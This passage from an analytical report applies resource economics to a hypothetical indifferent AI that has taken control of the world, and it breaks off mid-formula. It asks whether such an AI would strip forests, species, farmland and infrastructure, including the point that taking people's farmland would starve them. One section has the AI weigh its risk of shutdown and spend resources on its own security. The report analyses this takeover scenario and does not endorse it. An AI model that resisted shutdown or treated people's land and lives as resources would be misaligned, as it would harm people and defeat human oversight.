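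The AI would still have reasons of its own to limit the heat. Freitas cites an estimate that a tiny force sensor would give a wrong reading 0.2% of the time at 300 kelvins and 3% of the time at 500. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that computers may be easier to cool in space, so the AI might move its industry there. It might also shade the Earth to offset the extra heat, which would help its machines but deprive plants of light. None of these measures would reliably keep the surface fit for life.

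Freitas was more interested in how heat would slow the machines and reveal their presence. Starting from a single machine and multiplying about 2.7-fold every 100 seconds, they could consume the biosphere in about two hours if heat were no obstacle. Keeping the warming to 4°C, which he took to be roughly the threshold for immediate detection, would stretch this to about 20 months, or about nine months using current estimates of living mass. The delay would give people time to respond, but it wouldn't protect them from an AI that nobody can stop, because such an AI has no need to stay hidden.

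### What people's bodies and land are worth

Human bodies are the smallest of the resources considered here. Without water, all the people alive weigh about 130 million tonnes. Burning that mass would release 2.4 × 10^18 joules if it were all protein and 5.2 × 10^18 if it were all fat. The sunlight reaching the Earth supplies either amount in half a minute or less. An average person's body contains 300 to 650 MJ, about as much as one square metre of solar farm generates in a year or two. People contain only about 0.01% of the carbon in living things.

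At 100 watts, a person needs about 3,150 MJ of food energy a year to stay alive, at least five times the energy in their body. Growing that much takes about 200 square metres of land at the average rate of plant growth, even if people could eat every leaf and root. Solar panels on the same land could generate around 70,000 MJ a year, more than a hundred times the energy in the person's body.

As with a forest, the land is worth less to the AI because the panels take resources to build and other sites are available. But an AI short of sites would have a much stronger reason to take people's farmland than to take their atoms, and losing the farmland would starve them.

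## What discount rate would a far-sighted optimizer use?

In the earlier example, the AI kept its power line at a 5% rate of return and dismantled it at 70%. A patient AI would not necessarily use a low rate and keep most things, because patience lowers only the pure time preference ρ. The holding rule uses the rate of return *r*, which can be very high even for a patient agent. Economists relate ρ and *r* with the Ramsey formula.

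### Ramsey's formula

The formula is

*r* = ρ + *ηγ*.

Here *γ* is the yearly growth in what the agent uses for its final goal. For a person this is consumption, and for the paperclip AI it is the wire it makes into paperclips rather than more factories. *η* measures how quickly extra units lose value as the agent gets more of them. If *η* is 1, doubling what the agent has halves the value of an extra unit. If *η* is 2, doubling cuts that value to a quarter, and if *η* is 0, the value never falls.

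The formula comes from comparing a unit used today with the proceeds of investing it for a year, which are about 1 + *r* units. Each of those units is worth less to the agent than a unit today, by ρ because it comes later and by *ηγ* because the agent will have more by then. The agent should invest more today if *r* is greater than ρ + *ηγ*, and less if it is smaller, until the two are equal.

The two percentage points of the British government's 3.5% rate that reflect rising incomes are the *ηγ* term. A government takes future growth as given and works out *r*. For an AI that controls its own investment, technology determines *r*, and the AI has to choose how fast to expand. Rearranging the formula gives that growth rate as *γ* = (*r* − ρ)/*η*.

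*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a series of posts on how fast an automated economy could grow, uses this version. In one illustration, industry could grow at a rate of 0.59 a year if its owners reinvested everything. They consume part of the output, so it grows at 0.32, which fits a *ρ* of 0.1 and an *η* of 1.5. If *ρ* were zero, they would invest more and growth would rise to 0.39. The return on a new factory would be 0.59 in both cases.

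(These rates compound continuously, so 0.69 means doubling every year. The 70% in the earlier examples compounded once a year, which is the same as a continuous rate of 0.53.)

Patience therefore affects how much an agent invests, while *r* depends on what it can build. Over longer periods, patience also affects *r* indirectly, because an agent that invests more uses up its best opportunities sooner, and *r* then falls. A patient agent's low ρ gives it a low *r* only if growth stops altogether, because *γ* is then zero and the formula becomes *r* = ρ.

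Until then, even an AI with a ρ of exactly zero has to compare every asset with the best alternative investment, as with the copper in the old power line. It is comparing what each choice would give it at the same date, so impatience doesn't affect the comparison.

### Open-ended and limited goals

Binder reports that economists' estimates of *η* for people usually fall between about 1 and 2, and that the average answer in a survey of more than 200 economists was 1.35. An AI's *η* might be quite different. If the AI values the billionth paperclip as much as the first, its goal is linear in resources and its *η* is zero.

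Ramsey's formula then has no solution while industry is growing quickly, because the right-hand side is zero and *r* is not. The AI could make more paperclips next year by investing its wire this year, so it reinvests everything. If growth had no limit, it would never make a paperclip. In practice, it would switch to paperclips once its investments returned too little to justify waiting. Until then, it would require every asset to earn the full industrial rate of return, and would expand faster than human owners with the same technology.

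Once an AI that wants exactly a million paperclips has them, it has no use for a tonne of copper that doubles every year, except to guard against losing or miscounting the paperclips. It would keep or dismantle the power line depending on which made the million more secure. It could leave most of the world alone, since few assets would make any difference, but it would still dismantle one if that made the paperclips even slightly more secure.

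### How fast automated industry could double

In the growth phase, the most important return is the rate at which automated industry could reproduce itself. Binder estimated it from US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and from data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. He then replaced human labour in his model with robots and computers, and calculated how fast the whole system could expand if it reinvested all its output. His main estimates assume no new technology beyond what automation requires.

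| What the estimate includes | Growth per year, plants staffed around the clock with normal downtime | Growth per year, plants never stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The last row corresponds to doubling every 14 or 9 months. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate, because machines could then replicate themselves.

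These figures assume factories designed for human workers and for low interest rates. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves out offices and other things only people need, brings average plants closer to the best ones, and replaces durable machines with cheaper ones that wear out sooner. It also allows a return to older methods that used more labour and less equipment. Binder's central estimate then rises to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling every four to eight months.

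Delays in construction make it harder to go much faster. In a simple version of his model, each unit of industry produces *a* units of new industry a year, which take *τ* years to start working. The growth rate *λ* satisfies

*λ* = *ae*^(−*λτ*).

With a six-month delay, industry with an *a* of 1 grows at about 0.70 a year. Doubling *a* raises the growth rate to only 1.13, whereas it would double the rate without the delay.

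Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers better technology, but only for energy. Thin plastic solar panels that last one year, along with their cables and batteries, could double the energy supply in ten days to a month. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains and might well slow the rest of the economy, so the growth rate this implies is closer to a ceiling on *r* than an estimate of it.

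Growth would also start more slowly than the table suggests. In a later article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machines that make them. Robot production currently doubles about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, and cannot grow much faster until new factories open.

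The rate of return can be high even if growth starts slowly. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot doing the work of someone who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock. An AI short of robots would have a very good use for any spare metal and machinery. Existing machine tools and power stations would be more valuable to it for the same reason.

Critics have questioned the estimates. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck because their supply chain is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment the economy would need, so the economy could expand the chip sector to make up for the delays. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objected that the analysis shows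 such growth is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

Grilo's point matters less here, because this AI already has effective control and a reason to expand. The argument about chips is harder to settle. But *r* could be far below 0.69 and still affect how the AI treats assets. In Binder's pessimistic case, robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects and factories keep their present hours. The rate is still 0.33 before accounting for delays and depletion, slightly above the 0.30 at which the AI would dismantle the power line.

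The growth phase cannot last indefinitely. Binder estimates that his solar panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the land on Earth. The world now uses roughly 18 terawatts, so reaching that limit would take between eight and nine doublings. Reaching the Sun's whole output would take about 44, so at one doubling a year, even an AI that surrounded the Sun would have no more sunlight left to capture in less than half a century.

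### The cosmic cost of delay

After that, the AI could expand to other stars and galaxies. Delay would also lose resources here, because the universe is expanding and some galaxies move permanently out of reach every year. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses more than 10^29 potential human lives, if computers could simulate people.

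Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. That implies that each year of delay loses less than a billionth of the total value. He assumed that value keeps adding up as the number of lives grows and that later lives count as much as earlier ones. A patient AI with a linear goal treats paperclips in the same way.

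*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) allows a more precise figure. It places everything we could ever affect within 16.5 billion light years. A light signal sent a year later reaches about one light year less far. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the reachable volume shrinks each year by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord warns that these limits may not apply if the expansion of the universe is not accelerating.

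Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe self-copying probes, each with a payload of about 30 grams, that would land on asteroids and build whatever else they needed. They estimate that about six hours of the Sun's output would launch enough probes to begin settling the whole reachable universe. *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, a summary of their paper, puts 762 million galaxies within range of probes travelling at 80% of the speed of light, and 4.13 billion within range at 99%. An AI that spent a thousand years making its probes faster would therefore gain far more than it lost by waiting.

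The small amount of energy also affects *r*. Once the AI has launched its probes, an extra tonne of copper on Earth barely helps them. The AI's territory could keep growing for billions of years while the return on further investment at home is close to zero. At that stage, the main loss from using a resource a year later might be one part in several billion.

That tiny rate does not apply to the growth phase. The sunlight that reaches the Earth takes about 1.5 million years to equal six hours of the Sun's total output, so the AI would first want to build collectors in space. Even if it were delayed that long, it would lose less than 0.03% of the reachable universe. But an indifferent optimizer prefers any gain to none. It would take the copper from a power line if the copper would bring its expansion forward by more than the line's services would, even though the difference is negligible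 beside everything it expects to get. How little it would lose by leaving things alone matters to whether it has any reason to spare people.

### The risk of shutdown or replacement

An AI that doesn't value later outcomes less just because they are later still has to discount for the chance that it won't be there. People might shut it down, or a successor with different goals might replace it. If the chance of this is *h* each year, the AI has a (1 − *h*)^*t* chance of lasting *t* years. At 1% a year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century. At 10%, it has about the same chance of lasting a decade.

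For results that depend on the AI's survival, *h* works in the same way as pure time preference, so Ramsey's formula becomes

*r* = ρ + *h* + *ηγ*.

The British government's allowance for catastrophic risk is a term of this kind. Binder also notes that an explosively growing economy might be unstable enough to make this part of the discount rate large.

In the growth phase, *h* usually doesn't affect the choice between two assets, because an AI that was shut down would lose both the power line's services and the output of a new mill. A high *h* matters more when the AI can achieve something today that will outlast it, such as making paperclips that nobody will melt down. An AI with a linear goal would then stop investing if *h* were greater than the return on industry. At a return of 0.69, *h* would reach that level if the chance of shutdown were about 50% each year.

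Once growth slows, a much smaller risk matters because the industrial return no longer outweighs it. That risk may be millions of times greater than the loss of cosmic resources from delay.

The AI can also reduce *h* by spending resources on its own security. If it has effective control, people should pose little risk to it, and the main remaining risks would be accidents, errors in copying its goals and perhaps rival AIs. No one has the data to estimate *h*, so the 1% below is only an illustration.

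| Source of discounting | Yearly rate | Time for a future unit to lose half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Return on automated industry, present methods (Binder) | 0.59 to 0.95 | 9 to 14 months |
| Return on automated industry, adapted methods (Binder) | 1 to 2 | 4 to 8 months |
| Shutdown or replacement (illustration) | 0.01 | 69 years |
| Cosmic cost of delay (calculated from Ord) | 0.0000000002 | 3.8 billion years |

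### When the rate of return falls

The AI would therefore face a very high discount rate for some years or decades, and possibly a very low one afterwards. A simple example of how this affects value is an asset that yields 1 unit of services a year for ever, needs no upkeep and occupies a site with no other use.

If *r* stays at 0.69 forever, the asset is worth 1/0.69, or about 1.4 units, today. Nearly all of that value comes from the first few years, and income after year ten adds only about a thousandth of a unit.

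If *r* instead falls to one billionth after ten years, the permanent income is worth a billion units from then on. Resources double ten times before then, so each of those units is worth 1/1,024 of a unit today. The asset's present value is therefore nearly a million units, even though the AI's goal and the asset's services have not changed.

This enormous value depends on the AI having no other way to get those services later. If it could build an equivalent asset in year ten for 1,000 units, keeping the original would save it at most 1,000 units at that date, which are worth about 1 today. The asset's total value is then at most about 2.4, including 1.4 from the first ten years.

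If the asset's materials would fetch 20 units today, the AI does better by dismantling it. It can invest the 20 units, which grow to 20,480 by year ten, then spend 1,000 on a replacement and keep the rest. If the AI could never replace the asset, it would keep it, because nearly a million is much more than 20.

In general, if the growth phase lasts *T* years at a rate *r*, the asset is worth

(1 − *e*^(−*rT*))/*r* + *e*^(−*rT*) × *L*,

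where *L* is the value of its later services at the end of the growth phase. *L* can be no more than the cost of getting the same services in another way. Patience protects what the AI cannot rebuild, and does little for what it can.

Rebuilding here means replacing the services an object provides, which may be much easier than replacing the object itself. The AI might never be able to recreate the forest above its reservoir, with all its species, but if it only wants to stop landslides, a concrete wall is enough. The forest would be irreplaceable to the AI only if it provided something a wall could not, such as information about living things. How much such things are worth preserving is a separate question, as is whether to use up a natural stock or live off its growth.

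The protection also depends on how secure the AI is, because an AI that expects to lose control within a century or so gains little by waiting. With a 1% yearly risk of shutdown in the mature phase, the later income is worth only about 100 units in year ten instead of a billion. That equals 0.1 of a unit today, so even an irreplaceable asset is worth about 1.5 units in total.

A longer growth phase has a similar effect. A billion units received after thirty yearly doublings, instead of ten, are worth slightly less than 1 unit today. After 44 doublings, enough to use the Sun's whole output, they are worth almost nothing. An irreplaceable asset with a fixed yield could therefore be worth less than scrap metal if the AI expected to grow for that long. An asset whose services became more valuable as the economy grew would keep much more of its value. For instance, if a record made every factory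 slightly more efficient, its yearly value would double whenever the number of factories did, which would offset the discounting.

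## Would a patient owner use up a natural stock or live off its growth?

Patience conserves a resource most when the owner has nothing else to invest in. Koopmans (1974), in *Proof for a Case where Discounting Advances the Doomsday*, studied a planner in charge of a fixed stock, such as a fuel, that people need to live. They must use at least a certain amount each year, and they all die when the stock runs out. The planner decides how much they use, but cannot make the stock grow or exchange it for anything that does.

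If people use an amount *q* in a year, that year has a value *v*(*q*), which is zero at the minimum and rises with *q*, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. The planner maximizes total value over all years, discounting later years at the rate of pure time preference ρ. Koopmans proved that if ρ is zero, the best plan uses the same amount every year until the stock is gone. If ρ is positive, use starts higher and falls over time, and the stock runs out sooner when ρ is higher.

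Suppose, using invented numbers, that the stock is 100 units, people need at least 1 unit a year, and *v*(*q*) is the square root of *q* − 1.

| Pure time preference ρ | Use at the start, units a year | Years until the stock runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 50 |
| 1% | 3.2 | 40 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 22 |

At the bare minimum of 1 unit a year, the stock would last a century. Even a perfectly patient planner uses it up in 50 years, because a year at the minimum is worth nothing in this model. The best plan adds years only until the fuel for one more year would add just as much value if spread over the other years.

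The result also depends on each extra unit being worth less than the one before. Suppose an AI needs 1 unit of fuel a year to keep running and turns the rest into paperclips, each as valuable to it as the last. Each additional year of running uses up a unit that could have made paperclips, so the AI would burn the stock as fast as its machines allowed, even with a ρ of zero.

### Ores and fuels when other investments exist

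Koopmans's planner cannot invest the fuel in anything else. An owner who can build factories has to compare the gain from leaving a resource in the ground with the rate of return *r*. The economist Harold Hotelling worked out the consequences in 1931. *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule* (Livernois, 2009) gives the modern statement of his rule, which is that the net price of a nonrenewable resource (its market price minus the cost of extracting one more unit) must rise at the rate of interest. If it rose more slowly, owners would extract the resource now and invest the proceeds, and if it rose faster, they would leave it in the ground.

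The holding rule gives the same result. Ore underground provides no services and needs no upkeep. If its site has no other use, the only benefit of waiting is the rise in the ore's material value, Δ*M*, so the owner should wait only if Δ*M* is at least *rM*. An AI that controls everything has no market price to consult, but it can use the ore's value to its own industry instead. At a 70% rate of return, it should leave ore worth 100 units today in the ground only if the ore will be worth at least 170 next year.

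Some ore could meet even that condition. A metal that every factory needs becomes more valuable as the number of factories grows, and the AI may expect better machines to reduce the resources needed to extract it. The AI would also leave poor ores alone for a time, because the machines needed to mine them would be more productive elsewhere. But once an ore's net value rises more slowly than *r*, the AI gains by extracting it, however patient it is.

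The AI also loses less by mining a metal early than by burning a fuel early. It can later recover the copper in a motor and use it again, but it can burn a tonne of coal only once.

### Clark's rule for stocks that grow

Unlike ores, forests and fish stocks grow, so an owner earns a return by leaving them alone. But Munro and Sumaila (2015) recount in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* that the mathematician Colin Clark showed a private owner might still reduce a fishery below the stock that gives the largest sustainable catch. The economists Crutchfield and Zellner had concluded in 1962 that a private owner would never do this. In a 1973 article, Clark wrote that a corporate owner of a biological resource "might actually prefer extermination to conservation".

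Let *x* be the size of the stock and *F*(*x*) its natural growth in a year. An owner who harvests exactly this growth keeps the stock constant. Leaving one more unit unharvested changes each later year's growth by *F*′(*x*), the marginal growth of the stock. Harvesting that unit and investing it instead yields *r* a year. If harvesting costs nothing, the owner should therefore reduce the stock as long as its marginal growth is below *r*, and stop when

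*F*′(*x*) = *r*.

This is Clark's rule in its simplest form. To apply it, an owner needs to know how growth depends on the size of the stock. Biologists often use the logistic formula,

*F*(*x*) = *bx*(1 − *x*/*C*),

where *b* is the growth rate of a small, uncrowded population and *C* is the capacity, the largest stock the site can support. Growth is slow when there are few plants or animals to reproduce, and slow again when they crowd each other. Marginal growth is *b*(1 − 2*x*/*C*), and setting it equal to *r* gives the best stock:

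*x* = (*C*/2)(1 − *r*/*b*).

An imaginary forest has a capacity of 100 units and a growth rate *b* of 5%. If the rate of return elsewhere is zero, the owner keeps the forest at 50 units, half of capacity, where it yields its maximum of 1.25 units a year. At 2%, the best stock is 30 units, which yields 1.05. Cutting the forest from 50 units to 30 loses 0.2 units of growth a year, but the 20 units of timber earn 0.4 a year elsewhere. Cutting it from 30 to 20 would lose 0.25 and gain only 0.2, so the owner stops at 30.

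At 5% or more, the best stock is zero. No part of the forest ever grows faster than 5%, so the owner does better to fell all of it and invest the timber. (Munro and Sumaila mention that Clark also gave a stricter condition, which requires the discount rate to be more than twice the growth rate, or 10% here.)

An AI in its growth phase would be far above either threshold. At a continuous return of 69% a year, 50 units of timber would become the equivalent of 100 within a year, while the standing forest would yield 1.25. So even an AI with a ρ of zero would cut down the forest.

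Faster-growing species fare better. If *b* were 100% a year, an AI with a 69% return would keep the stock at about 15% of capacity. Bacteria and algae can multiply so quickly that the AI would keep a useful culture of them at close to half of capacity. Under Clark's rule, whales and old forests are therefore at risk at much lower rates of return than bacteria and algae. In a model with many harvested species, Taylor and Weder (2023), in *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions*, likewise find that species go extinct in order from the slowest-growing to the fastest.

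A far-sighted AI would also consider what happens when *r* falls. Suppose its resources double every year for ten years, after which *r* is close to zero. If it leaves 1 unit of the imaginary forest standing today, the forest will grow back to 50 units in about 92 years. An AI that expects to last a billion years would give up 1 unit of timber now for a permanent harvest later. But if the AI faces a 1% yearly risk of shutdown after the growth phase, the future harvest is worth only about 0.06 units today, so the AI would cut the last unit too.

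### When the last fish costs too much to catch

The simplest version of Clark's rule assumes that the owner can harvest a nearly empty sea as cheaply as a full one. In reality, boats take longer to find fish when there are fewer of them. Munro and Sumaila give a fuller rule, which Clark and Munro published in 1975. Each additional fish left in the sea now has two benefits, extra growth and a lower cost of catching the others. The owner should hold the stock where

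marginal growth + (yearly saving in harvest costs ÷ profit per unit harvested) = *r*,

with the saving measured for one more unit of stock.

Suppose a fish stock grows exactly like the imaginary forest. Each unit is worth 1 once caught, and catching it costs 10/*x*, where *x* is the stock. The cost is 0.1 with a stock of 100, but with a stock of 10 it equals the whole value of the catch. The best stocks are then as follows.

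| Rate of return | Best stock if harvesting is free | Best stock if harvesting costs 10/*x* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 55 |
| 2% | 30 | 40 |
| 5% | 0 | 25 |
| 69% | 0 | 11 |

If the owner can earn 2% a year elsewhere, for instance, the best stock to keep is 40. At that size, one more unit of stock adds 1% a year in growth. It also saves 0.0075 a year in harvest costs, which is 1% of the 0.75 profit on each unit caught, so the total matches the 2% available elsewhere. At 69%, the owner fishes until almost no profit is left, but some fish survive because catching them would cost more than they are worth.

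Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, used this point to criticize an earlier model by Vernon Smith. Smith had assumed that halving both the number of fishermen and the number of fish would halve the catch, which implies that a small enough crew can always make a profit, even from the last few fish. Sinn objected that the ocean stays the same size, so the remaining fish are spread more thinly and each fisherman catches fewer. If catching the last fish would be infinitely costly, a profit-maximizing owner always leaves some of the stock, however slowly it grows.

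Sinn gave two exceptions. Animals that gather in herds or shoals, such as the Peruvian anchovy, can remain easy to catch until the last group is gone. A species may also need a minimum number of individuals to sustain itself. If hunting is still profitable below that number, the owner can doom the species without finding every animal.

Both exceptions matter for an AI. Trees stand still, so the last hectare of forest may cost no more to fell than the first. Better machines would also make scattered animals cheaper to catch. If the cost in the example fell from 10/*x* to 1/*x*, an AI with a 69% return would leave about 1 unit of fish instead of 11. A species that needed 5 units to sustain itself would survive at the higher cost but die out at the lower one.

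### Services of the living stock and its starting size

A patient owner also counts the services a standing forest provides. If a unit of the imaginary forest's timber is worth 1, an AI with a 69% return keeps the last unit only if its services are worth at least 0.64 a year, since growth provides the other 0.05. A forest directly above the paperclip AI's reservoir might meet that condition, but trees in a distant valley probably would not.

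Olson and Roy (1996), in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*, proved that when an owner benefits from the remaining stock as well as from the harvest, those benefits can save the stock even if the discount rate is above its growth rate at every size. In one of their examples, a small population grows by 10% a year. Marginal growth is higher in a medium-sized population, but their formula implies that it never exceeds 37%.

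At a discount rate of 10%, the owner stops harvesting a small stock until it recovers. At 45%, the owner exterminates a small stock but conserves a large one. At 47%, only stocks of intermediate size survive. The owner of a very large stock gains so little from leaving more for next year that it cuts the stock to a level where exterminating it is the best choice. The range of stock sizes that survive can become arbitrarily small as the rate rises, so stocks are least protected during an AI's growth phase.

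The starting size can matter for simpler reasons too. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979) assumed that the net benefits of harvesting are not proportional to the harvest. They found that when the interest rate is above the species' growth rate, extinction is the best policy only if the initial stock is small. A large stock might survive, for example, if a forest's owner has a mill that can use only a certain amount of wood a year. If the forest grows by more than that, the owner has no reason to exhaust it, whatever the interest rate. An AI that could quickly build more mills would remove this limit.

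An owner with a low discount rate may still exterminate a small stock. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) considers a species that dies out if its population falls below a minimum. Just above that minimum, the population grows so slowly that an owner would have to wait a very long time for a worthwhile harvest. The paper proves that if the initial stock is close enough to the minimum, the owner does better to exterminate the species at once. This holds at low discount rates, and even if harvest costs become infinite as the stock approaches zero, as long as some harvesting is still profitable below the minimum.

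An AI would inherit many stocks that people had already reduced. *Economics of overexploitation revisited* (Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn, 2007) reported that about a quarter of the world's fisheries had stocks below the size that gives the largest sustainable catch. Most of these stocks were presumably far from the point where Cropper's result applies, but a rare whale or tree species might be close to it.

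Clark's rule can also include existence value, the value people place on a species simply because it exists. Munro and Sumaila note that including it can prevent extinction even if harvest costs never rise. An indifferent optimizer would not value a species in this way.

### Competition for land

Clark's model explains why an owner might kill off a species for what its members are worth, but not why a beetle that nobody wants to buy would die out. Swanson (1994), in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised*, argued that such losses have the same underlying cause as overhunting. Societies choose which assets to invest in, and they replace a species that yields too little with something that yields more.

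Clark's model came from fisheries, where few other activities compete with the fish for the sea. It could therefore treat the capacity *C* as fixed and the habitat as free. On land, an owner decides how much habitat a species gets. Swanson, in *The International Regulation of Extinction*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the same model, adds the cost of that habitat. The owner should give a species more land only as long as

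value of the extra growth on one more hectare ÷ price of the hectare ≥ *r*.

A hectare that would earn *g* a year forever in its best other use has a price of *g*/*r*. The condition therefore requires the extra growth on a hectare to be worth at least *g*, which is the site value in the holding rule. If it is worth less, the owner converts the land and the species loses the food, water and light it needs. Swanson calls this "undercutting" and considers it the direct cause of most extinctions.

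The imaginary forest shows how strict the test can be. It yields at most 1.25 units a year, so the owner clears it if the site would earn more than that in another use. This holds even when *r* is zero. A higher rate of return lowers the threshold, because the owner also has to count interest on the standing timber. The highest site value at which the owner would still keep the forest is

*C*(*b* − *r*)²/4*b*.

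| Rate of return | Best stock | Yearly harvest | Interest on the stock | Highest site value at which the owner keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 2% | 30 | 1.05 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 4% | 10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 5% or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patience therefore offers less protection than Clark's rule alone implies. An owner with an *r* of zero keeps the forest at half its capacity if the land has no other use, but clears it entirely if the site value is 2.

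For an AI that wants energy, the most obvious competing use of the land is solar power, which yields more than twenty times as much energy as average plant growth. An AI that valued the forest only for the energy in its wood would clear the trees, even at an *r* of zero, once their site could generate about 5% more power than the best vacant site.

This is the closest that resource economics comes to the argument about atoms. In both, the owner has nothing against the living thing and destroys it because the resources it takes up have a better use. But in Swanson's model, the owner need not want the creature's body. The land and sunlight it uses are reason enough to remove it, even if its material value *M* is zero and the owner does not know that the species exists.

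The economic version is also more specific, because the outcome depends on whether a particular site has a better use. Moss on a permanently shaded cliff might survive long after the AI has cleared a rainforest, even though both contain useful atoms.

Swanson also discusses benefits of species diversity that ordinary landowners tend to ignore. Diversity provides information, such as useful genes, and insurance against the failure of the few crops people rely on. These benefits spread across the world, so no single country has enough reason to pay for them. An AI that controlled everything would receive all of them and would therefore count them in full, but only to the extent that they helped its goal. Insurance against crop failure is worth little to an AI that needs no crops, and it might be able to keep the genetic information in a freezer or a database instead of a forest.

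### Whales and fish

The bowhead whale of the eastern Arctic is a good test of Clark's model because the species grows slowly and hunters wanted its products. According to Allen and Keay's *Bowhead Whales in the Eastern Arctic, 1611–1911* (2006), Dutch, German and British whalers were already hunting it intensively between Greenland and Spitsbergen in 1611. By 1911, no significant permanent population remained there.

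This alone doesn't show that a single owner would have exterminated the whales, because the whalers were competing with one another. In *Saving the Whales*, Allen and Keay (2004) asked what would have happened if regulators had managed the early Dutch industry solely to maximize its profits. Under the usual assumptions of fisheries models, the whales would have survived and the whalers would have earned more. But Allen and Keay considered those assumptions implausible. Under assumptions closer to the historical conditions, no regulation could have both raised profits and preserved the whales.

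Evidence from modern fisheries is more encouraging. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn studied bigeye and yellowfin tuna in the Pacific, and northern tiger prawns and orange roughy in Australia. In all four fisheries, even that of the slow-growing orange roughy, the most profitable stock was larger than the one that gives the largest sustainable catch. The University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) explains that once the fish had recovered to the target level, boats needed 20 to 30% less effort for about the same catch. Fishing began to lose money long before the stock was gone.

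Clark and his colleagues disputed how far these results could be generalized. Munro and Sumaila describe the disagreement using a formula for the catch,

*h* = *qE*^*α* *x*^*β*,

where *E* is fishing effort, *x* is the stock and *q* is a constant. The exponent *α* measures how strongly the catch responds to extra effort, and *β* how strongly it responds to the abundance of fish. For a species that stays in dense shoals, *β* is close to zero. Clark showed that if *α* and *β* add up to more than 1, extinction is never the most profitable outcome, whatever the discount rate. If they add up to 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes it so. In one of the four fisheries, Grafton's group had itself estimated a sum of exactly 1.

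In *Maximum economic yield*, Grafton, Kompas and colleagues (2010) tested further cases, including discount rates above the species' growth rate, and concluded that aiming for the most profitable stock size is sustainable under a wide range of conditions. But for an AI, that conclusion depends on fishing costs staying high. The results for the four fisheries are based on human boats and prices, and an AI's machines could be much cheaper to run.

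### Losses on land

Other evidence supports Swanson's emphasis on habitat. Taylor and Weder cite an estimate that people prey on almost a third of the world's vertebrate species. People do not prey on the rest, or on most of the millions of insect species, so harvesting cannot be the direct cause when one of these species disappears.

The 2019 global assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, found that changes in land use had done the most damage to nature on land and in fresh water since 1970, followed by harvesting, while harvesting had done the most damage in the sea. Swanson's model predicts this pattern, because far more activities compete with wild species for land than for water.

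The two causes are hard to separate in individual cases. Swanson's example is the African elephant, whose estimated population fell from about 1.3 million in 1979 to 609,000 in 1989 while the ivory trade flourished. Clark's model seems to fit, since elephants grow slowly and ivory was expensive. Governments responded by banning the international trade. But most of Africa had made private ivory trading a crime ten or twenty years before the decline. Swanson argues that the underlying problem was that countries invested so little in the elephants, including in the land and management they needed.

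Taylor and Weder write that North American buffalo numbers first fell because of habitat loss, then collapsed after an innovation in tanning created a market for raw hides. An AI could produce similar shocks whenever it discovered a new use for some living material.

In Taylor and Weder's model, hunting and habitat loss together are worse than either alone. Normally, as hunting shrinks a population, the survivors have more room and reproduce faster, which slows the decline. Habitat loss limits that recovery. If demand also shifts to the remaining species each time one disappears, many species can go extinct in a short period. An AI that cleared land while harvesting whatever was left would create both conditions.

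Documented vertebrate extinctions since 1900 have run at 22 times the natural background rate, according to research that Taylor and Weder cite. But in many developed countries the rate has fallen over the past half-century as governments have passed laws to protect endangered species. Those laws apply even where killing the animals or converting their habitat would be profitable, and in this report's terms they are cases of sparing. People sometimes act against what the economic models predict, but they do so because they value other species for reasons that an indifferent optimizer would not share.

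## When is existing infrastructure worth keeping rather than replacing?

Clark's rule does not apply to infrastructure, because a stripped power grid does not grow back. But an existing grid has an advantage over a new one because its construction cost is sunk, meaning that no later decision can recover it, so it should not affect what the owner does next. Under the holding rule, an existing grid is worth keeping if it covers its upkeep, the interest on its scrap value and the value of its site. A new grid would also have to cover its construction cost.

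The AI may therefore be better off keeping an asset that it would never build today. How long this remains true depends on how quickly the alternatives improve or come to require fewer resources.

### The scrapping rule

Around 1960, economists began to develop vintage-capital models, in which each machine keeps the technology of the year it was built. The Norwegian economist Leif Johansen was one of the pioneers, and *From Macro Growth to Disaggregated Production Studies* (Førsund and Vislie, 2011) lists sunk cost and irreversibility among the key concepts in his work.

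Bardhan and Priale (1996), in *Endogenous Growth Theory in a Vintage Capital Model*, state the scrapping rule common to vintage capital models. An owner scraps a machine when the wages of the people operating it equal the value of what it produces. Until then the machine earns a surplus over wages, called a quasi-rent, and the owner keeps it running however outdated it is. What the owner originally paid for it doesn't affect the decision. This rule applies when neither the machine's scrap nor its site has any value.

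If *T* is the age of the oldest machines in use, the rule is

*b*(*t* − *T*) = *w*(*t*),

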